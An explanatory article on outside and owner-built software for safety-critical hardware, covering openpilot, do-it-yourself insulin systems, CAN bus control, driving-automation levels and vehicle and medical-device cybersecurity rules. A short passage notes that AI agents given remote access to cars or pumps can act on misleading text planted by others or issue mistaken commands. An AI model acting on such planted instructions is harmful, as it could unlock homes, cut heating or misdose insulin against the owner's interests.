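# Third-party and user-built AI software on cars, medical devices and other safety-critical hardware

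## Safety-critical consumer hardware and how outside software reaches it

Safety-critical hardware is any device that can injure or kill someone by acting wrongly or failing to act. Cars and insulin pumps are the best-known consumer examples, but the small industrial computers that run a workshop press or a farm's pumps are safety-critical too. The manufacturer usually writes the software that runs these machines, but some owners install software that someone else wrote: a driving program for a family car, a dosing program that commands an insulin pump or, since 2026, AI agents that operate a device on the owner's behalf.

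These owners are a small minority, but there are many of them. Downs (2025), in *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open-Source AID Systems*, put the number of people using self-built insulin systems at tens of thousands worldwide. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had begun examining about 30,000 add-on driving devices.

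### From a camera to the wheels

A car holds its lane on a motorway using parts that most recent cars already have. Sensors, such as a camera, a radar and a steering angle gauge, take measurements. Actuators, such as the steering motor and the brakes, act on the physical world. Control units are small computers that each read some sensors and command some actuators, and a modern car can have as many as 150. Each control unit runs its own firmware, the software stored inside it. The units exchange messages over shared wiring, most often a type called the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, which the German supplier Bosch began developing in 1983.

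openpilot, an open-source driving program from the US company comma.ai, makes a convenient example because anyone can read its code. It runs on a device that the owner fixes to the windscreen. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report on the company, gives the price as $999 and describes a unit that combines cameras with a computer and plugs into the car's control network.

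A neural network, a program that learned from recorded driving instead of following hand-written rules, uses camera images to predict the path the car should follow. A planning program then works out how sharply the car must turn over the next few seconds to stay on that path. About 100 times a second, another program converts the planned turn into the steering command that the car model accepts, allowing for its weight, tyres and steering gearing. According to *openpilot Documentation*, the command then passes through a separate component that holds the safety code before it leaves the device.

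The control units on a CAN bus share a wire, and every unit receives each message sent on it. A standard message begins with a label showing what it is about, followed by up to eight bytes of data, and units ignore messages whose labels do not concern them. Nothing in the basic format proves which unit sent a message, so a control unit can respond to a well-formed command from a newly connected device.

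The steering control unit receives the message, and its firmware checks the request. On the first cars that openpilot supported, the message requested a steering force in a given direction rather than an angle. If the firmware accepts the request, the unit sends current through the steering motor, which turns the front wheels. The angle sensor then reports the new position on the bus, and openpilot compares it with the target and adjusts the next command to correct the difference. Engineers call this a closed loop.

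### Who is driving

Nothing in that loop determines who is responsible for the car while it runs. The industry's scale for this is the SAE levels of driving automation, which the engineering body SAE launched in 2014.

| SAE level | What the system does | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment, as emergency braking does | The person |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The person |
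| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | The person, who must supervise constantly |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions and may ask the person to take over | The system, while engaged |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and needs nobody to take over | The system, while engaged |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | The system, while engaged |

The most important distinction here is between Level 2 and Level 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, states the rule for the lower levels: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". This applies even when the driver's feet are off the pedals and nobody is steering. openpilot is Level 2 because it centres the car in its lane and adjusts its speed. The most capable factory systems are also Level 2. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page that the NTSB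 (the US transport accident investigator) updated in April 2026, places today's consumer cars at driver assistance and partial automation, with an attentive person still in charge.

The weak point of Level 2 is the human supervisor. The NTSB's crash investigations found that partial automation is considerably limited in detecting hazards and that drivers can disengage from driving for long stretches. The agency therefore wants cars to monitor drivers and warn them when their attention drifts. openpilot also has a camera for this purpose. Because driver monitoring is software, whoever controls the software on a Level 2 car also controls how closely the car monitors the driver.

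### From a glucose sensor to the pump

Medical devices follow the same pattern more slowly. In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas produces little or none of the insulin cells need to take up sugar from the blood. Years of too little insulin can lead to blindness and kidney failure, and too much at once can lower blood sugar enough to kill within hours. Automated insulin delivery links a glucose sensor, a dosing program and an insulin pump into one loop. FDA's *What is the pancreas?*, an explainer from the US medical regulator, counts the patient as a fourth part, since food and exercise keep changing the blood sugar level that the system is meant to hold steady.

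According to *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, the pump in the Omnipod 5, a commercial system, is a 26-gram pod that sticks to the skin, holds up to 200 units of rapid-acting insulin and stays on for up to three days. A separate sensor on the body sends the pod a glucose reading every five minutes. The reading is an estimate of blood glucose because the sensor sits in the fluid between the cells. Every five minutes, a dosing program inside the pod uses the current glucose value and where it is heading to command a tiny dose. The pump's drive, the actuator, pushes the insulin through a thin tube under the skin.

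Most artificial pancreas systems are "hybrid", according to *Artificial Pancreas* from NIDDK, the US diabetes research institute. The user still has to count the carbohydrates in each meal and enter them, and some of the insulin depends on that entry. A wrong entry can therefore affect the dose, as a wrong sensor reading can.

A wrong insulin dose is harder to undo than a bad steering command, even though pump commands come five minutes apart and steering commands a hundredth of a second apart. A driver can usually overrule the steering by gripping the wheel, but insulin already under the skin cannot be removed and keeps working for hours. A pump that wrongly stops also does harm, but more slowly.

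The FDA allows the program that decides an insulin dose to run on a pump, a computer or a phone. This is a large part of why outside software has advanced so far in diabetes care, because someone other than the pump's manufacturer can write a program that runs on a phone.

### Four routes in

Outside software can join these loops at different points, and the point of entry largely fixes what the software can do.

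The most restricted route for outside software is an app on a platform that the manufacturer has opened to others. On a car, this is usually a navigation or music app on the dashboard screen. It can use the display and speakers, and perhaps read the car's speed or location, but it cannot steer or brake because the platform enforces a sandbox that limits the data and functions an app may use. In medicine, an approved app can control much more. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, CamAPS FX, a clinically approved app from the British company CamDiab, ran on an ordinary Samsung phone, took readings from a Dexcom sensor and directed a pump from the Korean firm Sooil over Bluetooth, resetting the insulin rate every 8 to 12 minutes. An app can still use only what the platform's owner allows, and the owner can later withdraw that access.

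An added device instead sends its own commands over the existing control network. The best-known example is comma's windscreen unit, which can use only the functions for which the car already accepts electronic commands. Many compatible models must have factory-fitted electric power steering and adaptive cruise control, according to 汽车商业评论. On some cars openpilot controls both steering and speed; on others it only centres the car in its lane, while the factory cruise control handles following distance and braking. In the second arrangement, the steering and braking programs come from different developers, neither of whom tested the two together as a single product in the way a carmaker would. In both arrangements, the car's own firmware stays in place, along with any checks it applies to incoming commands.

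Self-built insulin systems work in much the same way. An app on the user's phone reads the sensor, calculates a dose and commands a compatible pump over Bluetooth or through a small radio bridge. Downs stresses that the software, unlike the pumps, does not have FDA approval. Part of the reason, as *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* points out, is that each user of OpenAPS, an open-source project from 2015, has to build and set up a personal copy, so no company sells a finished product for a regulator to approve. Building a copy mostly means following detailed instructions and takes no advanced coding skill.

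Added devices can also run code written by people outside the company that makes them. comma's setup process lets an owner choose custom software instead of the company's release, and volunteers maintain forks, which are modified copies of an open-source program. A device's brand may therefore not identify who wrote the software that is steering the car.

*Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US regulator NHTSA, warns that even a harmless-looking gadget, such as a fleet tracker, could be used to influence a car's brakes or steering. It advises carmakers to authenticate every third-party device, limit its access, and place strict filters between the parts of a car's network. It also quotes the statutory definition of motor vehicle equipment, which covers anything sold as an accessory or addition to a vehicle, and NHTSA counts software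 as equipment. An add-on driving unit such as comma's is hard to exclude from that definition, even though comma's documentation carries the label "alpha quality software for research purposes only".

Replacement firmware reaches deepest because it takes the place of the manufacturer's code inside a control unit. It can change everything that unit commands, including limits the factory code enforced. Engine tuning is a familiar, long-standing example. New firmware in one unit can send messages to other units but does not rewrite their code, and it cannot raise a motor's physical limits. Manufacturers restrict this route by signing firmware, so the control unit accepts new code only if it carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. NHTSA recommends signing because it makes malicious software harder to install. The check blocks an owner's unsigned code as well as a thief's, which is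 the source of much of the dispute over software locks.

The newest route is through a machine's remote controls, and it leaves the machine's own software unchanged. Many cars and heating systems, and some medical devices, come with a phone app or online service that lets the owner control them from a distance. An AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions through tools without a person directing each step, can use the same interface once the owner gives it access. It can use only the functions the interface offers, such as unlocking the doors, warming the cabin, changing a thermostat or, on some cars, creeping out of a parking space. It cannot steer in traffic, because the interface has no such command and an internet connection is too slow and unreliable to carry a hundred corrections a second. Even with so few functions, an agent could do damage by unlocking a house at night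 or turning off the heating in a hard frost. Where a pump's app lets the wearer order a mealtime dose, the pump would deliver a dose the agent ordered by mistake just as it would one the wearer ordered.

### Why industrial controllers belong here

A programmable logic controller is an industrial computer that runs machinery in a fixed, timed cycle. It reads its sensors, runs its program once, sets its outputs and starts again, usually many times a second. These controllers are used in car plants and refineries, but may also be found in a joinery with one automated saw, on a dairy farm or in the boiler room of an apartment block. Their owners are often small businesses with no engineers on staff, which depend on outsiders for their software about as much as motorists do.

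A controller's maker normally ships it without a program for the job at hand, and a contractor writes that part, so outside code is normal. People dispute which further code, such as a downloaded app or an AI agent, may run beside the program that keeps a press from closing on somebody's hand. The person at risk is often an employee, who chose neither the machine nor its software.

### Two things that people call "AI software"

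In some of these machines, such as cars running openpilot, the AI is a trained model inside the control loop. It does a narrow job repeatedly, and it typically fails by misperceiving the road, for example by missing a stopped car or misreading a faded lane line. A general AI agent sits outside the loop and, like a person using the device, decides what to ask it to do. It can handle a vague request such as "get the car ready for the morning", but it can also misunderstand the request or act on misleading text that someone else has planted. Testers can run a driving model on recorded drives, but it is much harder to define a complete test for an agent with access to several devices and an open-ended set of instructions.

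Most insulin-dosing programs use conventional control methods rather than trained models, according to *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of these systems. Some use a mathematical model to predict glucose and choose the dose that best meets the target, and others apply a formula to the gap between the glucose reading and the target. An engineer can write down and inspect these rules, unlike a neural network's learned weights. The safety record of user-built insulin systems is therefore, on its own, limited evidence about the safety of trained models that drive cars.

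### Who has a say

Five parties have an interest in the software a machine runs. The owner paid for the machine and usually uses it. The manufacturer designed the hardware and wrote the original software. The software author may be a company, a loose group of volunteers or a single person maintaining a fork. A regulator, such as NHTSA for US cars or the FDA for US medical devices, sets rules and investigates failures. Bystanders share the road, the building or the shop floor with the machine, and nobody asks for their consent. Cars put them at much more risk than medical devices do, because a car that fails to brake can kill a stranger, while a faulty insulin dose mostly endangers the person who installed the software.

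There are three competing views on who should decide what software a device can run. The first is that the owner should decide, because the machine is their property and they live with the result. The second is that the manufacturer should decide, because only it has designed and tested the device as a whole. The third is that anyone may supply software, as long as a part of the device that this software cannot alter blocks dangerous commands.

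## The case for letting owners install and change the software

The belief that owners should decide what software their devices run grew mostly out of frustration with particular products. In diabetes care, it began with an alarm that was too quiet.

Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, moved to Seattle in 2010, far from her family in Alabama. She sleeps heavily, and the low-sugar alarm on her glucose sensor could not reliably wake her. Some young adults with type 1 diabetes go to bed well and die in their sleep, and the leading explanation is a drop in blood sugar that they don't notice. According to proto.life's *Medicine Ignored This Insulin Problem. Hackers Solved It* (2018), Lewis texted her family every morning to show that she was all right, and they started making calls if no message came by a set time.

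John Costik, an engineer in Rochester, New York, had the missing piece, a program that sent his young son's sensor readings over the internet to a watch on Costik's wrist. Lewis saw his tweet about it in January 2014 and wrote to him, and he shared the code. Other parents joined in, including Lane Desborough, whose display software, Nightscout, gave the wider project its name. Costik explained in Sweet Life's *CGM in the Cloud* that the tool was "too good to keep to ourselves" and that only open source could spread it without years of waiting. Patients and developers had already coined the movement's slogan, #WeAreNotWaiting, at a Stanford meeting in 2013, according to MedTech Dive.

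With live readings, Lewis built a louder alarm. She and Scott Leibrand, a network engineer whom she later married, then wrote a program that predicted her blood sugar, and in December 2014 they connected it to an old Medtronic insulin pump that accepted outside commands. Lewis gives that date in *Diabetes Data*, but O'Donnell and Quigley (2026), in *Transformations in Diabetes Care*, put the first loop in 2013. Lewis and Leibrand launched OpenAPS in February 2015 so that others could build the same thing. Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others developed Loop, an iPhone app, that year, according to *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*. Medtronic began selling the MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system to combine sensor, pump and automatic control, in June 2017, when Lewis had relied on her own system for more than two years.

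### The Comma One

comma.ai came to open source through a dispute with a regulator. Its founder George Hotz, already famous for hacking the iPhone, announced the Comma One in September 2016. It would cost $999, fit a few Honda and Acura models and do roughly what Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, did.

NHTSA wrote to Hotz about the Comma One on 27 October 2016. The agency asked fifteen questions, set a deadline of 10 November and threatened a fine of $21,000 for each day after that, according to The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016). It urged him to delay sales until he could ensure the product was safe, and warned that it could prohibit sales if it found a defect, as Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) reported. It did not tell him to cancel the product, but he did so the next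 day, tweeting that he would rather build technology than deal "with regulators and lawyers".

NHTSA's letter fits the reading in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation*, that the agency wanted the evidence of safety it expects from everyone in the industry, better than it fits the story open-source supporters often tell, of a regulator crushing a small inventor. A critic of the agency argued in *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* that Tesla's Autopilot and similar systems could never have started under such a regime, but conceded that Tesla could answer many questions that comma could not, because Autopilot did not rely purely on machine learning. Two weeks is a short deadline for a tiny company, but Hotz did not answer the letter, so we don't know how NHTSA would have responded.

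On 30 November comma published the openpilot code for free, with plans for a device to run it. Hotz told Webber (2016), in *American start-up Comma.ai releases open-source autonomous driving kit*, that putting plans online was "a whole lot more like free speech" than selling a product. He also did it for business reasons. He told Korosec (2016), in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*, that he wanted a network of cars whose recorded driving would improve the software. Hobbyists who built their own units would supply those recordings.

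comma now sells hardware again. In late October 2026 it claimed more than 30,000 cars on the road and about 414 million miles driven. These are the company's own figures, and the mileage probably includes stretches when the human drove unaided: at an earlier count of about 100 million miles, comma put openpilot's share at 56%.

### Ownership

The simplest argument is that the machine belongs to the person who bought it. iFixit, a US company that publishes repair guides, campaigns under the slogan "If you can't fix it, you don't own it". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, has argued that copyright law should not stop people from reading and changing the software in a vehicle they bought. O'Donnell and Quigley describe a complaint from people with diabetes that device makers kept glucose readings inside their own products, so patients could not freely use measurements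 of their own bodies.

Subscription fees strengthen the case for letting owners replace the software. TechRadar's *I replaced Ford BlueCruise with an open-source driver-assistance system* (August 2026) describes how a reviewer replaced a $500-a-year subscription with a $1,000 device. His car already had the hardware BlueCruise used, but Ford charged him yearly for the software.

Ownership gives a buyer a good claim against a manufacturer that wants to keep control after the sale. The claim is much weaker against the public, since owning a car doesn't entitle a person to drive it without brakes. But ownership does shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to lock the software. They need a safety reason, while the owner needs no special reason to unlock it.

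### Unmet need

Diabetes care offers a strong argument for user-built insulin systems. OpenAPS's founders wrote in their launch announcement that commercial systems were probably at least three years from approval and might not suit everyone. Home-built systems were also cheaper. In 2018 the parts cost less than $1,000 even in the worst case, according to proto.life, while the commercial 670G listed at $7,250 before insurance. Others wanted finer control. Gary Scheiner, who runs a US diabetes practice, complained in Drug Topics' *Hacking Diabetes* (2022) that commercial systems let users adjust very few settings.

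Demand for home-built systems has lasted so far, although the need shrinks as approved products improve and a pharmacists' representative in the same article expected little demand in the long run. O'Donnell and Quigley describe a Canadian clinic that sets up open-source systems for its patients, partly because insurers there cover only some of the cost of commercial ones. They also credit the movement with pushing companies to launch sooner, and say industry insiders widely agree. That is plausible, but one of OpenAPS's own examples is weaker than it looks, because the sensor maker Dexcom had applied for approval of its remote-viewing product before Nightscout spread.

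The case is weaker for cars. In October 2016, comma itself wrote that the Comma One added no function that the Honda Civic lacked and simply did the job much better (Crowe, 2016, *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit*). A driver without better lane centring loses some comfort on long trips, whereas Lewis feared dying in her sleep. Good evidence that openpilot prevents crashes would change this comparison, but total mileage does not show that it does.

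### Code that others can read

Holders of this view say that open software is safer because strangers can find its mistakes. For insulin dosing the claim has real content, since a patient can check the original OpenAPS calculation by hand. The OpenAPS reference design gives its core as:

eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity × insulin still active)

Insulin sensitivity is how far one unit lowers a person's glucose. Someone at 180 mg/dL, with two units of insulin still active and a sensitivity of 40, should end up near 100. If this forecast is above the target range, the program raises the background flow of insulin for half an hour. If it is below, the program reduces or stops the flow. When the forecast and the current trend conflict, the program cancels its adjustment and the pump returns to its normal schedule.

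Being able to read the code helps only if people do so and act on what they find, and one case suggests that they do. Users of iAPS, a popular insulin-dosing app, worried that its lead developer was releasing updates without enough testing, and about 50 volunteers took some of the code and started a separate project, Trio, with more open review. O'Donnell, who belongs to the movement himself, and Quigley see the split as a community policing its own safety. But until then people had been dosing insulin with updates that other members considered undertested, and nobody had the power to stop a release.

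openpilot is harder to inspect. Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code for Free* (2016) pointed out that comma had kept back the driving data its algorithms depended on. Outsiders can check the code around the neural network, including the part that limits steering and braking, but since nobody can read its learned weights as rules, they have to test the network by running it. Carmakers' closed systems have the same problem and hide the surrounding code as well, so openness is still worth something here, only less than in a pump.

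### Products the maker no longer supports

Manufacturers go bankrupt or stop supporting old models while the hardware still works. The US electric car maker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, and owners of its Ocean SUV formed an association to keep the cars running. If only the manufacturer may change the software, a fault discovered after support ends will never be fixed.

Diabetes users often cite their old pumps in support of this case, but the example also counts against it. Hanselman, a software developer, wrote that he ran his home-built system on a cracked, 15-year-old, out-of-warranty pump he had found on Craigslist. He and others sought out such pumps because they still obeyed outside commands, which the makers of newer pumps had blocked. Volunteers kept useful hardware in service, but they also gave people a reason to trust their lives to worn machines with weaker security, at least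 until 2019, when Loop gained support for a version of the Omnipod that was still under warranty.

Volunteers can also stop supporting a device. O'Donnell and Quigley report that some of the movement's maintainers have burned out and others have taken jobs in industry, and OpenAPS warns newcomers that it has no customer service. Still, volunteer support is better than none for the owner of an abandoned device.

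### Risk to oneself and to others

OpenAPS describes each user as running an experiment on themselves, which it says people have a right to do and the FDA does not regulate. proto.life described the agency as choosing not to enforce its rules for the time being, so the legal position was less settled than OpenAPS suggests. After the FDA warned against unapproved systems, JDRF, a US diabetes charity, said that each person should weigh the risks and benefits from their own perspective. Its head, Aaron Kowalski, has type 1 diabetes and was an early user of Loop.

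The right to risk one's own life does not cover the children who make up about a third of OpenAPS users, whose parents built the system for them. Parents can fairly answer that they already decide every day how much insulin, a potentially lethal drug, their child gets, and that no option is free of risk. In *Emotional and Physical Health Impact in Children and Adolescents and Their Caregivers*, 60 families from 16 countries reported better sleep and less worry about low blood sugar at night, but this was a web survey, which reaches mainly families for whom the system worked. Randomised trials have since provided better evidence than such reports.

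The argument is weaker for cars, because passengers and bystanders share the risk without having agreed to it. NHTSA's 2016 letter warned of danger to "other road users" as well as customers. Fortune (2017) described Hotz as turning public roads into "his own personal laboratory".

comma's reply was that the driver remains in charge. It promised that pressing either pedal or the cancel button would return full control at once, and that its commands would stay within the limits Honda's own system used. NHTSA had anticipated this and called it insufficient, because some drivers would very likely use the product beyond its intended purpose. The agency was right about that. A pedestrian gains nothing from the driver's formal responsibility if the driver has stopped watching the road, which the NTSB found does happen with partial automation.

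A better reply is that bystanders never consented to Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise either, so requiring their consent would rule out factory systems as well as added ones. This is a good argument for treating comma and the carmakers alike, but comma would then owe the public the same evidence of safety, which is what NHTSA requested in 2016. The agency is now looking at the question again, after five crashes that killed three people.

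### The limits that holders accept

Few people in either community want software without limits, and several of the limits they wrote are strict. The original OpenAPS program cannot order a single large dose, because a fault that repeated the order could kill. It can only change the background insulin rate, up to the lowest of the pump's own maximum, three times the day's highest scheduled rate, and four times the current scheduled rate. Someone whose schedule peaks at 1 unit an hour and is now at 0.5 would get at most 2 units an hour. The designers chose these caps so that, even in the worst malfunction, the wearer could offset the extra insulin by eating sugar. A later version gives small automatic doses, each no more than a third of what the program calculates the person needs.

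AndroidAPS, a related app for Android phones, requires users to complete a series of objectives before it doses automatically. The closed loop becomes available at the seventh objective, according to AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features*. The app's developers also capped the background insulin rate by type of patient, such as 2 units an hour for a child and 10 for most adults.

Supporters of owner-modified software disagree with manufacturers about who should set its limits. They accept limits that they can read and, if necessary, change. A determined owner can edit such a limit out of a personal copy of the program. The pump itself, however, enforces the maximum rate in its settings and ignores any command above that rate, from any program.

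## The case for leaving control with the manufacturer

In May 2019 the FDA warned people with diabetes against insulin systems it had not reviewed, after a patient using a home-built one survived an accidental overdose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019), the agency had generally approved the individual parts, but nobody had tested or cleared them for use together.

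Carmakers and device makers argue that the company that tested a complete machine should decide what runs on it. Software such as OpenAPS has careful dosing caps, but nobody has tested them with every pump, sensor and phone that a user might combine.

### One changed assumption

A manufacturer's safety work starts with a list of hazards. For each hazard, engineers decide what the machine must do to avoid it and write down what they assume about each part. Then they test the assembled machine, and the results are valid only as long as those assumptions are true.

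Consider a car that brakes by itself for stopped traffic. The figures here are invented. The car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and the hazard is that it runs into a stationary queue. The engineers assume that the sensors recognise the queue from 80 metres away, that the brakes begin to act half a second later, and that the software then slows the car by 6 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is:

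distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The car covers 12.5 metres during the delay and 52 metres while braking, so it stops about 15 metres short of the queue. Track tests confirm the figure.

The owner now installs a driving program whose author dislikes hard braking and has capped it at 4 metres per second squared. The car still travels 12.5 metres during the delay, but braking now takes another 78 metres. It needs more than 90 metres to stop and has only 80, so it hits the queue at about 33 km/h.

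This car can crash even though nothing in it is broken. The sensors and brakes are the ones the manufacturer tested, and the new program does what its author intended. If the manufacturer timed its collision warning for harder braking than the new program applies, the warning also comes too late. A separate emergency braking system might still prevent the crash, but only if the new program left it working.

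Regulators use the same reasoning. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's vehicle cybersecurity rule, requires carmakers to assess the risks of a car's individual elements and of their interactions. *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), its companion rule on software updates, requires them to check whether existing test results still cover the vehicle after each update.

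That question also shows that the argument is easy to overstate. A change voids only the evidence it affects, though some defenders of manufacturer control talk as if any change voids all of it. Gentler braking, for example, has no bearing on a test of the door locks. A carmaker that changes its own software works out which results the change affects and repeats those tests. The FDA accepts something similar in medicine. It can review a whole insulin system or a single component designed to work with parts it has already authorised, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, explained after the 2019 warning.

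A narrower version of the argument still holds, because someone has to know which assumptions a change affects, and usually only the manufacturer has the full list. Whoever wrote the gentle braking program could not have known that the safety margin depended on a figure in someone else's files.

### Finding a fault and fixing it everywhere

Manufacturers also point to the work a recall involves. When software causes a crash, investigators have to establish which version the car was running. The manufacturer then has to find every other car with that version, check that a fix suits each one, and deliver it. R156 requires records for each of these steps. Carmakers must be able to identify every software version, list the vehicles each update is meant for, and check the update against each vehicle's last known configuration. If an over-the-air update fails halfway, the car must be able to return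 to the previous version or enter a safe state.

Modifying a car's software makes its faults harder to trace and correct, because the manufacturer's records no longer match what the car runs. Investigators may blame the wrong program, and the correction may be installed alongside code that nobody has tested it with.

*Artificial Pancreas Implantables* (James, Palmer and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on how clinicians should handle home-built insulin systems, argues that when patients build their own, nobody takes over the manufacturer's duties to report incidents, control versions and run recalls. The patient becomes user, installer and security administrator at once, so the main threat to the system is an honest mistake in a setting or a postponed update.

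They overstate the contrast in places. Their comparison table lists no clinical trials for home-built systems, although researchers have run randomised trials of open-source dosing. It also lists no reporting pathways, yet the FDA did learn of the 2019 overdose. The agency had no company it could tell to correct the fault and no list of people running the same code, so it warned everybody.

An organisation does not have to be the original manufacturer to keep such records. comma publishes counts of its cars and their mileage, so it evidently knows a good deal about the devices it has sold and could send them a correction. It has much less control over devices running forks.

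### Keeping attackers out

If a car or medical pump accepts software from anyone, an attacker may be able to install malicious software on it. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million US vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep on a motorway from miles away, through its internet-connected dashboard.

With signed firmware, the manufacturer signs each release with a secret key, and the control unit checks the signature against a matching public key stored inside it. Changing even one character of the code makes the check fail. A gateway is a control unit that sits between parts of the car's network and forwards only messages on an approved list, so the dashboard can read the car's speed without being able to apply the brakes.

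When supporters of owner control object that owners are not attackers, manufacturers answer that a machine cannot easily distinguish between the two. UNECE requires carmakers to consider threats that include falsified brake settings and airbag thresholds, devices plugged into the diagnostic port, and owners tricked into loading malicious software. In that last case, the owner's consent offers little protection.

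In June 2019 Medtronic recalled some of its older insulin pumps because a stranger nearby could send them commands by radio. The FDA knew of no patients harmed this way. People building their own insulin-delivery systems had been drawn to old Medtronic pumps because they accepted such commands, so the same feature supports arguments both for and against manufacturer control.

A valid signature shows who released the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is safe. If somebody steals the signing key, a possibility that R155 also lists, the thief's software will pass the check on every car that accepts that key.

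### What the rules require

In the EU and Britain, an approval authority checks each new type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it in volume, and the two UN regulations are now part of that check. Under R155, the manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a working cybersecurity management system. It must assess the risks of each vehicle type, protect against them, and test the protection. It must also watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. These duties continue after production ends, until no vehicle of that type is in use.

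R156 has a similar structure and its own certificate for managing updates. Besides the records described above, it requires carmakers to protect updates against tampering, to tell users what an update changes, and to ensure that installing one cannot endanger a moving car. The software company itemis lists the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea among the places where R156 applies. It does not apply in the United States.

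Both regulations apply to manufacturers, so neither forbids owners to install software. R155 requires carmakers to secure any space they provide on the car for aftermarket software, but does not require them to provide one. Emissions law is stricter. UK rules carried over from the EU require any vehicle with an emission control computer to have features that deter changes its manufacturer has not authorised, so a carmaker there could not unlock everything even if it wanted to.

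A company like comma also cannot obtain R155 approval, which is open only to vehicle manufacturers, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority. In April 2026 the UK proposed letting makers of separate electronic units apply for approval of the unit, with a further approval to cover fitting it to a car that is already approved. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that the UN group responsible has set up a sub-group to develop the idea. If the proposal succeeds, an add-on maker could show that its product is secure without being a carmaker.

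US law puts comparable duties on the makers of connected medical devices. Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022 (Morgan Lewis, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025). It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. According to Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy, a company seeking FDA authorisation for such a device must supply a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale, evidence of secure design and regular updates, and a software bill of materials, which lists the program's components.

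FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a version from June 2025, explains how to meet these duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the revision as a minor one that brings the text into line with new quality-management rules. An earlier draft, FDA's *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance*, separated device changes that may affect security from those that are unlikely to, much as R156 separates updates that affect earlier test results from those that do not.

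Section 524B applies to whoever submits a device, so it asks nothing of volunteers who publish dosing code or patients who build a copy.

| Rule | Where it stands in late 2026 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| UN R155, cybersecurity | New mass-produced cars in the EU since July 2024; new types in Great Britain since June 2026 and all complete vehicles from June 2027 | Supplement in force since January 2025; approval of add-on units under discussion |
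| UN R156, software updates | EU phase-in from July 2022 to July 2029; in Great Britain, the same dates as R155 for new types and complete vehicles | Amendments adopted in November 2025 call for software identification numbers |
| Section 524B, medical devices | US applications for devices that can connect to the internet | FDA guidance revised in February 2026 |

The British dates come from the Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme*, and VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* confirms that the first date took effect for R155. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the amendments to R156 passed by 42 votes to none.

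### Problems with the position

The argument assumes that the manufacturer still exists. Fisker failed less than a year after its first Ocean deliveries. *'Right to repair' is coming to cars* (Hong, 2026) describes how the owners' association brought in independent experts to work out how the software functioned, and negotiated access to Fisker's systems during the bankruptcy. R155's duties towards cars already on the road do not help if the company that owes them has closed. In May 2026, Germany asked the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles what should happen in that case.

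James and colleagues recommend that manufacturers who end support release their safety-critical code under an open-source licence. Defenders of manufacturer control can accept this, because their case depends on the company's ability to retest and repair, and it no longer holds once the company stops doing either.

Approved systems also fail. The NTSB has investigated crashes in cars with factory-fitted partial automation, and James and colleagues acknowledge that approved insulin systems still carry some risk, particularly when people use them outside the conditions in which they were tested. The usual reply is that approval is valuable because it makes somebody collect the failures and correct them, even though it cannot prevent them all.

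This is a good reply for insulin pumps, because the FDA reviews evidence before sale. It is weaker for cars in the US, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and no regulator has to approve a factory lane-centring system before customers use it. The reply is stronger elsewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, requires manufacturers to demonstrate their safety management to the authority every three years and to report annually, until production ends, on how the system operates.

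Outsiders can rarely check any of this. R155 lets manufacturers submit commercially sensitive evidence in confidence, and the authority tests only a sample of the security measures, focusing on risks the manufacturer itself rated high. Manufacturers reply that publishing the evidence would help attackers and competitors, and that the authority checks on the public's behalf. This is convincing for signing keys and attack-detection methods, but an attacker would seem to gain little from knowing what deceleration a stopping test assumed.

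The manufacturers' central argument is that outside developers cannot tell which test results their changes affect, but this is partly because manufacturers keep their assumptions secret. Hong cites a Congressional Research Service report which found that many carmakers limit outside access to their software because of competition.

Even at its strongest, the whole-system argument does not require the hardware manufacturer to hold control. James and colleagues attribute the trouble with home-built insulin systems more to the lack of an accountable organisation than to open code. Their example is Tidepool Loop, a version of the Loop app that the FDA cleared in 2023. The non-profit Tidepool, which makes neither the pump nor the sensor, had taken responsibility for the app throughout its life, including documentation, version control and evidence of safety. On this reasoning, control should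 go to whoever has tested the combination of hardware and software and will answer for it afterwards. That is usually the manufacturer, since few others have the data or the money.

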